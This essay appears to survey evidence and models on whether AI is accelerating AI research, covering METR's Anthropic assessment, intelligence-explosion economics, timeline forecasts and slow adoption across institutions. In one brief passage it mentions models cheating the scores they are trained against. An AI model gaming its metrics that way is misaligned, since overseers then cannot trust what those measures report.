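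### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would make progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as before. METR thinks other factors played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic's employees also disagree about the explanation. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. So AI is mostly speeding up people, who would have to be working far faster to account for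 the result.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI is speeding up the research. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. Faster research mainly speeds up one of the two parts of effective compute, the algorithms. If algorithms used to supply half of the growth in effective compute, they would have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Cotra allows for algorithms improving two to three times as fast.

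Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally for finding better algorithms, so labour uplift has to be the square of the acceleration in algorithmic progress. A two- to threefold acceleration therefore requires an uplift of four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so they need more and more help to keep up the higher pace. Cotra roughly guesses that the uplift needed today is tenfold. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, which would be worth far more than giving each of them nine colleagues.

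In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that even a sevenfold uplift is implausible, although he at first largely endorsed METR's findings and showed that a factor of seven could account for most of the acceleration. In Greenblatt's model, multiplying labour by seven is equivalent to multiplying experimental compute by about 11 (7^(0.55/0.45)). This implies that Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experimental compute to losing its best AI models. On similar assumptions, it should also prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing those models. Models that valuable would nearly count as a Superhuman AI Researcher,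 which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI can't yet do the most important work alone.

OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power or staff they would give up to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli reports that the median answer was 30% of the computing power or 40% of the staff. He calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3. The question is a good one because researchers had to state a specific trade-off, but GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the uplift compared with having no AI must be larger. OpenAI's researchers may also gain less from AI than Anthropic's do. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than the survey implies, though still far below seven.

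If labour uplift is too small to explain the acceleration, more computing power for experiments may explain the rest. Companies test many ideas in smaller training runs before a large one, and METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, not in compute for these experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli calculates that if experimental compute had risen to twice its usual trend, capabilities would improve 1.24 times as fast, with no change in labour uplift. He thinks something like this must have happened, because a company has a strong reason to give its researchers more compute when they can suddenly test more ideas. He concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

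This is a strong objection to METR's 80%, but Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and has no record of what the company spent. If he is right, AI is also partly responsible for the extra compute, because Anthropic would have had less use for it if AI had not made its researchers faster. How much of it to credit to AI is partly a matter of definition. Forecasters still need to separate the effect of faster researchers from the effect of more compute, because each new model may speed up researchers further, whereas compute for experiments is limited by power, chips and money, just as it is for training.

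Most of the evidence that might settle the matter is secret. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing items. METR also says much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement. Until outsiders can see the evidence, they should treat the 80% as informed opinion rather than a measurement.

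Readers also have to trust METR's independence. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. One member of its team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

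In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was less reassuring than the public statement, finding it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now passed the doubling threshold as well, while the company said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" it.

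All of this concerns one company, and others may be moving at a different speed. Tadepalli points out that Google DeepMind recently caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI on public benchmarks, even though its internal models had seemed weaker. If help from AI mostly decided the race, the companies with the best models should have pulled further ahead. Google's recovery is a reason not to apply METR's estimate for Anthropic to the whole industry, where METR's own figure of 1.4 is the safer starting point. It doesn't refute the estimate for Anthropic, because Google may have made up for weaker models with more computing power or better ideas.

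## Whether faster AI research leads to an intelligence explosion

Now that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the pace there could level off, fall back as researchers use up the easier ideas, or keep rising because each better model speeds up work on the next. Only a pace that keeps rising would amount to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an ever faster rate. In 1965, Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Economists who study research are less sure, because most fields need more and more work to keep progressing at the same rate.

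### The feedback equation

The economist Charles Jones published a model of this problem in 1995. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from his formula and apply it to AI software (algorithms and training methods):

g = k R^λ / A^β

The growth rate of the software is g, its level is A, the research effort is R, and k is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ lies between 0 and 1 and allows for duplicated work, since two teams on the same problem rarely find twice as much as one. More effort raises the growth rate. The growth rate falls as the software improves, because researchers make the easy improvements first, such as removing duplicated text from training data. A company with a fixed number of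 human researchers would therefore progress more slowly every year.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes:

g = k A^(λ − β)

Researchers usually describe the pace of progress with a returns parameter, r = λ/β. Progress speeds up if r is above one and slows down if it is below one. Roughly, r is the number of times the software doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

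The table shows how long successive doublings take if λ is 1 and the first takes six months.

| Doubling of AI software | r = 1.5 | r = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.8 months | 7.6 months |
| Third | 3.8 months | 9.5 months |
| Fourth | 3 months | 12 months |
| Fifth | 2.4 months | 15.1 months |
| First ten together | about 2 years 2 months | about 17½ years |

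When r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 1.59 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are doing it, so it takes 79% as long. When r is 0.75, each doubling takes about 2.5 times as much research, so it takes 26% longer even with twice as many researchers.

If the trend in the r = 1.5 column continued forever, the software would double infinitely many times within about 29 months. That can't happen, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that even approaching it is harder than models like this suggest. The obstacle is the generation time, which for AI is the time it takes to find an improvement, train a model that uses it, and put the new model to work. Growth can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time rapidly shrinks toward zero, and a training run that takes weeks would prevent that. Ord also describes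 growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't approach infinity by any fixed date. An intelligence explosion could take that form and still be extremely fast.

A value of r below one doesn't rule out a few years of very fast progress either. Full automation might give a company so many AI researchers at once that the first doubling took one month instead of six. With r at 0.75, each later doubling would take longer than the last, but the software would still improve a thousandfold in about three years.

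### Compute for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If a company has a thousand times as many researchers and the same number of chips for experiments, each researcher gets a thousandth of the computing power. Whether research keeps speeding up then depends on how well extra thinking can make up for the experiments researchers can't run.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula that gives the two inputs equal weight is:

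R = (½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L is research labour, from people or AI, and E is computing power for experiments. The next table shows the factor by which research effort grows if a company adds labour but no computing power.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | No limit |
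| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| Close to 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

When σ is above one, enough thinking can replace experiments. Researchers might get the same information from theory, smaller tests, or better-chosen experiments. When σ is below one, adding AI researchers can't push research effort past a fixed limit. The feedback loop then fades once the company gets near it, even if r is well above one.

Scarce compute weakens the loop even when σ is exactly one, as in Greenblatt's formula, where software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55. If better software adds labour but no experiments, r has to exceed about 1.8 for progress to speed up, so the 1.5 in the first table would not be enough.

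Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. In their basic model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so scarce chips would not stop an explosion. When they accounted for experiments at the scale of the largest models needing more compute every year, σ was about zero, which implies the opposite. Both estimates are uncertain because their data on research compute and wages were limited.

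The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. More efficient algorithms reduce the computation needed for an experiment of a given size, so a company with a fixed number of chips could run more experiments each year. But if some methods work only in very large models, as Davidson suggested, the company has to test them in increasingly large models. A leading company could measure this fairly directly by checking how often a result from a small run also holds in a large one.

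### Estimates of the loop's strength

Outsiders have no good measurement of r for AI research as a whole. Erdil and Besiroglu, two of the founders of Mechanize, worked with Anson Ho to estimate it for narrower kinds of software, including computer vision and programs that solve logic problems. Most of their estimates were above one. They warned that all the estimates had serious flaws, and some covered only a few years.

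Tadepalli thinks a single r hides an important distinction between capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. He draws it because, in Jones's formula, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible.

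AI's capability limits how much it can speed up research. Tadepalli assumes an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, which means they are hard to substitute for one another. If AI can do half the tasks, his formula implies that even unlimited AI labour makes research only about six times faster. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370 times. (Amdahl's law gives limits of only two and ten times, because it assumes that extra work on the automated tasks can't make up for any of the work AI can't do.) A company gets near the limit only if it can run enough AI researchers, and if its supply of chips is fixed, running more of them requires better efficiency. An intelligence explosion therefore needs returns above one for both capability and efficiency.

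Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. He derived the capability figure from METR's time horizons, so it may be too high if METR's tasks are tidier than real research. But efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and its rate of progress is the largest source of uncertainty. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The result therefore depends heavily on the annual efficiency gain, which Patel and Han's small-model experiment put at 1.9-fold and Redwood Research estimated at 4.5-fold.

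The 49% is probably too high as a forecast, because Tadepalli left out computing power for experiments and training. An explosion with an r of 1.07 would also begin slowly. Under the first table's assumptions, the doubling time would take more than five years to fall from six months to three, which is hard to reconcile with superintelligence arriving soon after AI takes over research.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop as it works today, while people still do much of the research, by estimating how much more productive AI research becomes when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that the loop sustains itself if each point raises productivity by at least 15%. From the gains that AI engineers report, they estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. The AI Futures Project estimates that the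 index has been rising about 15 points a year. At that rate, a 9% gain per point would make research about 3.6 times as productive after a year, and a 15% gain would make it about eight times as productive.

Engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so the true figure may be below 9%. But Cunningham and colleagues also find that the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

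Ramez Naam, a technologist who is usually optimistic about new technology, thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself. Using Cunningham and colleagues' model, Naam (2026) concludes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger, while their own figures imply only about 1.7 times stronger. He relies partly on OpenAI's data about real research work, where AI does much less well than on benchmarks. He also argues that each further gain takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to keep up their present pace, which would leave little of AI's help to speed research up.

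Naam also argued in late September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. About six weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which weakens that part of his case. The estimate doesn't refute his main argument, because a loop can double the pace of progress and still be too weak to sustain itself. Refuting that argument would require showing that the speed-up continues when a company stops adding chips and staff, and no leading company has stopped. Naam says he could be wrong and asks for better data.

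The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic about an intelligence explosion. He expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" with or without one, and in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) he doubts that debates about AI safety should centre on the question. But it still matters to forecasters whether such systems arrive in two years or 14.

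### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project simulates a similar feedback loop many times under different assumptions. In each run, AI takes over more coding and gets better at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Both speed up software progress. Faster software progress and the expected growth in computing power produce more capable AI, which then does more of the research.

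To turn this into dates, the forecasters need to know how far today's AI is from an Automated Coder, an AI so useful for coding that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. They first used METR's time horizons to estimate this. But nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, so the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update added one method based on AI companies' revenue and another based on coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers).

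In the uplift method, an uplift of one means that AI gives no help, so the forecasters track the uplift minus one and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. In August, Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of two, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when an Automated Coder arrives. The uplift minus one therefore has to grow from one to 19, which takes about 4¼ doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder at about May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time closer to three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027.

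All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters say they may have been biased toward confirming their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the inputs.

Their forecasts have moved in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published in December, put full coding automation three to five years later than their previous model had, largely because they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's time horizons were growing faster, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him enough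 that he cut his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

METR's assessment of Anthropic then caused a much larger change. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, this had less than a 4% chance of happening. In August he had given even odds of a SAR before 2029. Now all the forecasters think one will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028.

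They used several methods:

| Method | When a SAR arrives |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability point on research | July or December 2027 |
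| Run the full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of the simple methods leave out further speed-up from automation, so they may give dates that are too late. Staff reports of uplift are probably too high, which would make the dates too early. Research taste is perhaps the most important input, and it is hard to measure. In the typical run behind the February date, AI had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

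The February date deserves the least weight. To get it, Lifland and colleagues discarded nearly all of the model's runs and kept the few that fitted METR's estimate. When so few runs fit the evidence, something in the model is probably wrong, and the runs that do fit may do so for the wrong reason. They got a later date when they kept only runs with both a small speed-up in May and a large one in November.

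Lifland and colleagues aren't sure why their model was so far off, and they call their analysis highly preliminary. One of their leading explanations is how the model treats coding AI that falls just short of an Automated Coder. They also infer that each capability point has recently added more to research productivity than earlier points did. Another possible problem, which Brendan Halstead had listed in August, is that the model didn't fully account for a rumoured backlog of pretraining gains that might speed up progress in 2026. If much of the acceleration came from that backlog, that part won't be repeated.

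All the November forecasts depend heavily on METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. If AI causes less than half of it, as Tadepalli argues, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of less than about 1.4, and the model's August dates need a smaller correction. Mowshowitz also thinks the evidence points to earlier dates, but in his review of the new forecasts he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had built something close to one by the end of 2028.

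### From AI research to everything else

The AI Futures Model treats the step from a SAR to TED-AI as more AI research, which the SAR would do quickly. Tadepalli points out that people who expect transformative AI much later usually dispute this step. They think it depends on data from outside AI research, which take time to collect however clever the researchers are. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its findings aren't evidence for either side. Tadepalli finds the objection plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

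An AI researcher can test a new training method in a few hours and see from the score whether it worked. An AI learning to manage a construction project may wait two years to find out whether its early decisions were good, and even then it might not know which mattered. Faster computers don't shorten that wait. Better algorithms might help the AI learn more from each project, and it could practise in simulations if people know enough to build accurate ones.

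ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, estimated how much this could matter with a variant of the AI Futures Model. He splits research taste into two skills. One is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at a large scale, which researchers can check fairly soon. The other is judging whether a better score means a model that is better at real work, which is much harder to check. If AI improves equally fast at both, his variant puts TED-AI in June 2027. If it improves at the second skill only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. The sixth is his assumption, since nobody has measured that rate, but it shows that slow feedback could add 20 months without stopping the process.

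AI could also accelerate only in the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these "narrow" capabilities and separate them from the "broad" ones that most of the economy needs. A company might then have an intelligence explosion in its laboratory, with rapidly improving algorithms and benchmark scores, while its models' ability to do most office work improved at an ordinary pace.

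### Learning on the job

Patel used to make a related objection. In June 2025 he argued that AI models were less useful than their test scores suggested because they didn't learn on the job. An employee becomes valuable over months by learning how a company works and correcting small mistakes. A language model starts each session with only what it learned in training and whatever notes people give it. He compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each play once and leave. Each new student gets only written notes on what went wrong before.

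Patel still thinks models can't learn on the job and are less productive because of it. Early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. He had come to think that AI could automate AI research without this ability, and that the automated research could then find a way to give it to models.

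Patel's main evidence is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from a high-school competition, and two years later one solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. Ord had objected that AI shows little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that the model solved the problem without being able to do either. He thinks this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics, where researchers want to understand their subject and a proof is often useful mainly for the ideas behind it. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method makes a better model, and they can find out by testing it.

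Patel also thinks much of AI research consists of combining existing ideas. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before they did. An AI that could draw on every published idea and try combinations without a break might have found it sooner. The example fits Patel's argument well, but it is easier to see which ideas to combine after someone has combined them.

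He also cites evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who use AI most increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. This spending shows that OpenAI values the agents, but it doesn't show how much they added to its research output.

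Readers raised two main objections, which Patel answered later that month. One reader, who uses AI at work every day, said he saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel largely agreed about the present, saying that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize Problems but can't edit his videos. But he said GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at basically everything it can do, and he expects automated research to produce a similar improvement in a single year. On this account, progress on a narrow set of research problems would eventually produce broadly capable models.

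Cindy Wu objected that a company can improve a score only after someone has defined it, and that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into scores that a model can't cheat. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as pretraining loss. He also suggested testing how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

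These measures are less adequate than he suggests. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. The relativity test would require training a new model for every attempt, and nearly all the attempts would fail with no sign of which came closest. The video game test is better, because it measures fast learning directly and a company can keep using new games. But a model could learn games quickly and still be poor at learning from a client's vague complaints.

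His other, stronger answer to Wu is that methods developed for one task often work for many. Researchers built the transformer for translation and first refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and both now help with a wide range of work. He also cites his study with Han, in which better training text explained most of the progress in pretraining. The improvements came mainly from better ways of filtering and generating text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other subjects. This finding supports his answer where useful text already exists, but it is weaker evidence about skills that people seldom write down, such as handling a difficult patient, where someone may first have to record how the work is done.

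### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Patel brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together in late November, expecting a debate, but they agreed on more than he had thought they would. Both consider an intelligence explosion in the next few years a serious possibility. They also agree that the gap between their probabilities isn't huge, and that society needs a workable plan in either case.

They disagree about what Erdil calls the software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software by many orders of magnitude before the process fades, while computing power stays fixed and real-world data stays roughly fixed. That might mean ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he thinks the evidence is too weak to support a higher estimate. The conflicting estimates of r and σ are a good reason for caution, but they don't show that a software-only singularity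 is unlikely.

Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, though it could also happen in 2028 or 2029. Once research is automated, he expects progress to accelerate a great deal, though he admits some uncertainty. He treats the weaknesses of current models, such as their need for enormous amounts of data, as research problems that automated researchers would solve fairly quickly. Erdil is less willing to assume that software research alone can solve them.

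This disagreement alone could explain the gap. Suppose, roughly, that both men put the chance that AI fully automates AI research before 2029 at 75%. Kokotajlo's 50% would then imply about a two-in-three chance that automation leads to an explosion in time, while Erdil's 20% would imply a little over one in four. Erdil may also expect automation to take longer, in which case they disagree less about what happens afterwards.

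Their predictions for 2027 are easier to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects robots that can fold laundry at about human speed and AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop. Erdil's predictions could come true whichever of them is right. If a company fully automated its research in 2027 and its progress then slowed, that would be strong evidence for Erdil's view. If no company automates its research that year, Kokotajlo's date will have been too early, but what happens after automation will still be an open question.

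## Why institutions and businesses may adopt AI slowly

If a company automates its AI research in 2027, hospitals, courts and factories will still have to put the results to use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to take decades, however fast the models improve. Narayanan still puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution, so he and Kokotajlo both expect transformative AI. They disagree about when it will come and whether a breakthrough inside a laboratory could bring it on suddenly.

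### From a model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor made their case in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They draw on older research on how innovations spread, and they divide that process into stages. The AI examples below come from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk of the same title.

| Stage | Electricity | AI | What sets the pace |
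| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | The principles of electromagnetism | Language models | Computing power, and how readily researchers leave fashionable ideas |
| Products | Lamps and motors | AI code editors | How quickly developers can learn from real use |
| Early use | A motor in place of a steam engine | People making simple apps for themselves | How fast people change their habits |
| Adaptation | Factories laid out around motors | Software tailored to each user | Changes to organisations and laws, which often need many parties to agree |

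The second stage can be slow even when the first is fast. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which a better car could drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. But the process took them more than two decades, because each version had to be safe before they could put many more cars on the road.

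Early use takes time because people have to find out what a product is good for and where it goes wrong. Adaptation is the slowest stage because no single firm or employee can do it alone. The stages also feed back into one another, since developers improve a product by watching how people use it. Even if AI methods improved suddenly, people and institutions would still have to go through these stages.

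The four-stage framework in "AI as Normal Technology" doesn't establish how long the stages take, which could be four years or forty. In their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that many readers find the thesis almost tautological. They base their estimate of decades on the histories of electricity, computers and the internet. Whether AI will take as long depends on what caused the delays in those cases and whether the same causes apply now.

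### Their view in 2026

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that adaptation to AI had hardly begun. He thinks that current models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved, because the main obstacles are outside the laboratory. For the same reason, he doesn't expect the next model to speed up the change much.

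Narayanan has changed his view more on what laboratories might achieve. In September 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but by July 2026 he called it achievable. In May 2026 the two also accepted that AI agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help. Narayanan expects self-improvement to make AI faster and more efficient in the near future. He doubts that it will make AI creative, because nobody has a clear test of creativity for a model to train against. The mathematics results of September, which came after his talk, make that doubt harder to sustain, although computers can check proofs, which gives models a clear test in mathematics.

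In a footnote to their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens. METR's estimate for Anthropic is therefore more relevant to their thesis than any benchmark score. Their example of translators has also changed. The original essay listed translators among the few workers who had suffered substantial job losses, but Narayanan's keynote said employment in translation had stayed about level.

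Some critics accept that AI will be adopted slowly but reject the conclusion that it is a normal technology. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the journalist Derek Thompson, who wrote *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI's dangers are unlike those of earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual impacts don't make a technology normal. The objection is fair, since a slow change can still be unlike any before it. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. Slow adoption by lawful businesses would therefore delay many of AI's benefits without delaying its use by criminals.

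### Mistakes, rules and purchasing

According to Narayanan, reliability is the concern people cite most often when they try to put AI to work. Like METR's 50% horizon, an average success rate doesn't show whether an agent always fails at the same tasks or may fail at any task without warning. If it always fails at the same tasks, a firm could give those to people. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined measured this difference.

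In a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and others propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy. They looked at whether an agent gives consistent results, handles small changes, detects its own failures, and avoids irreversible damage when it fails. Across models released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

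Small error rates add up when a job has many steps. If an insurer's AI agent gets each of 20 steps in a claim right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it handles only about two-thirds of claims without a mistake. To get 98% of claims right, it would need to be about 99.9% accurate at each step.

Optimists reply that people make mistakes too, and that an AI agent only has to save a firm more in labour than its mistakes cost. A second model can check the first and pass doubtful cases to a person. That should work for small refunds, first drafts and code with good tests. It works less well for surgery, where a short trial can miss rare but serious mistakes, as it can with self-driving cars.

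Regulation and liability also delay adoption, and this delay can continue after the technical problem is solved. Doctors who follow bad advice from an AI model are still liable for malpractice, and regulators treat much diagnostic software as a medical device. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but many of the uses were tasks like turning dictation into notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

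Rules can change quickly when governments want them to. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic, the American government relaxed its limits on which video appointments Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, would pay for. Patients had about 840,000 such appointments in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020. The technology had been good enough for years, so the old limits had long held back something useful. Some regulators are already loosening rules for AI. In January 2026 Utah began a trial that lets a system from the company Doctronic renew some routine prescriptions without a doctor signing each one. Regulation may therefore delay adoption by anything from a few months to decades, depending more on politics than on AI.

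Public bodies are also slow to buy new systems. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. A replacement would have to work with every airport's and airline's equipment, and engineers would have to install it without stopping flights.

AI companies can avoid part of this problem because their products reach people over the internet, on computers they already own. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered American government agencies their chatbots for a dollar. But adoption can slow even when access is easy. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months and then, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, took roughly another year to reach 200 million. They concede that instant access probably speeds up adoption slightly. The effect should be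 large for a civil servant who needs help with a letter, but almost nonexistent for an air traffic controller.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of the knowledge in organisations is unwritten, so AI developers will have to learn it separately in each industry and sometimes in each firm. An accounts clerk, for example, may know that one supplier always puts the wrong code on its invoices, and that another will stop delivering if a payment is two days late. Privacy concerns slow developers down further, because a hospital or law firm may be unwilling or unable to share its records with an AI company.

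In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) suggests that AI companies could pay people for permission to record their work, then add the recordings to the next training run. This is a good solution for jobs that many people do on a screen in much the same way. A recording of the clerk would show her correcting the code, and with enough examples a model could learn to do the same.

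Screen recordings are less useful for teaching an AI a job when the reason for an action never appears on the screen. If a clerk pays a supplier early because the supplier's owner sounded worried on the phone last month, the recording shows only the early payment. An AI with access to the firm's calls and messages might work out the reason, but only if the firm and the supplier allowed that access. In medicine, the law may forbid it. A nurse's knowledge of how to move a frail patient is even harder to record, because much of it is in how firmly she uses her hands.

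### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

Even an organisation with good models, permission to use them and the data it needs may gain little from AI until it changes how it works. The best-known historical case is electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why electric power had done so little for American productivity by 1900, although Thomas Edison had opened his first central power station in New York in 1882.

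In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Owners had to put machines where the shafts could reach them and often stacked workshops on several floors. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept everything else. They saved some fuel, but the factory worked much as before.

The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work required, build cheaper single-storey factories, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. They also had to hire, train and supervise people differently, and they spent years experimenting to learn how.

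Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, about a quarter in 1909, slightly more than half around 1920 and about 80% by 1929. Manufacturing productivity began to grow much faster only in the 1920s, four decades after Edison's power station opened. David attributed about half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

Two of the causes of this delay are weaker for AI. Cheap, dependable electricity was not available in many places until power companies built regional networks, whereas most offices already have the computers and connections they need for AI. Factory owners also had good reason to keep buildings that were still profitable. A law firm has similar reasons to keep its billing system and its way of training junior lawyers, but it can adopt AI without replacing its office. Forty years is therefore probably too long an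 estimate for work done on computers, though it is a better guide for factories, warehouses and hospitals, where the buildings and equipment are expensive.

Redesign also makes the early benefits hard to see in economic statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explained why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce 100 units a year, and it reassigns ten of them to reorganise its records, retrain staff and plan new procedures around AI. Output falls to 90 units while the wage bill stays the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The ten employees have produced something valuable, but the statistics don't count most of it as output.

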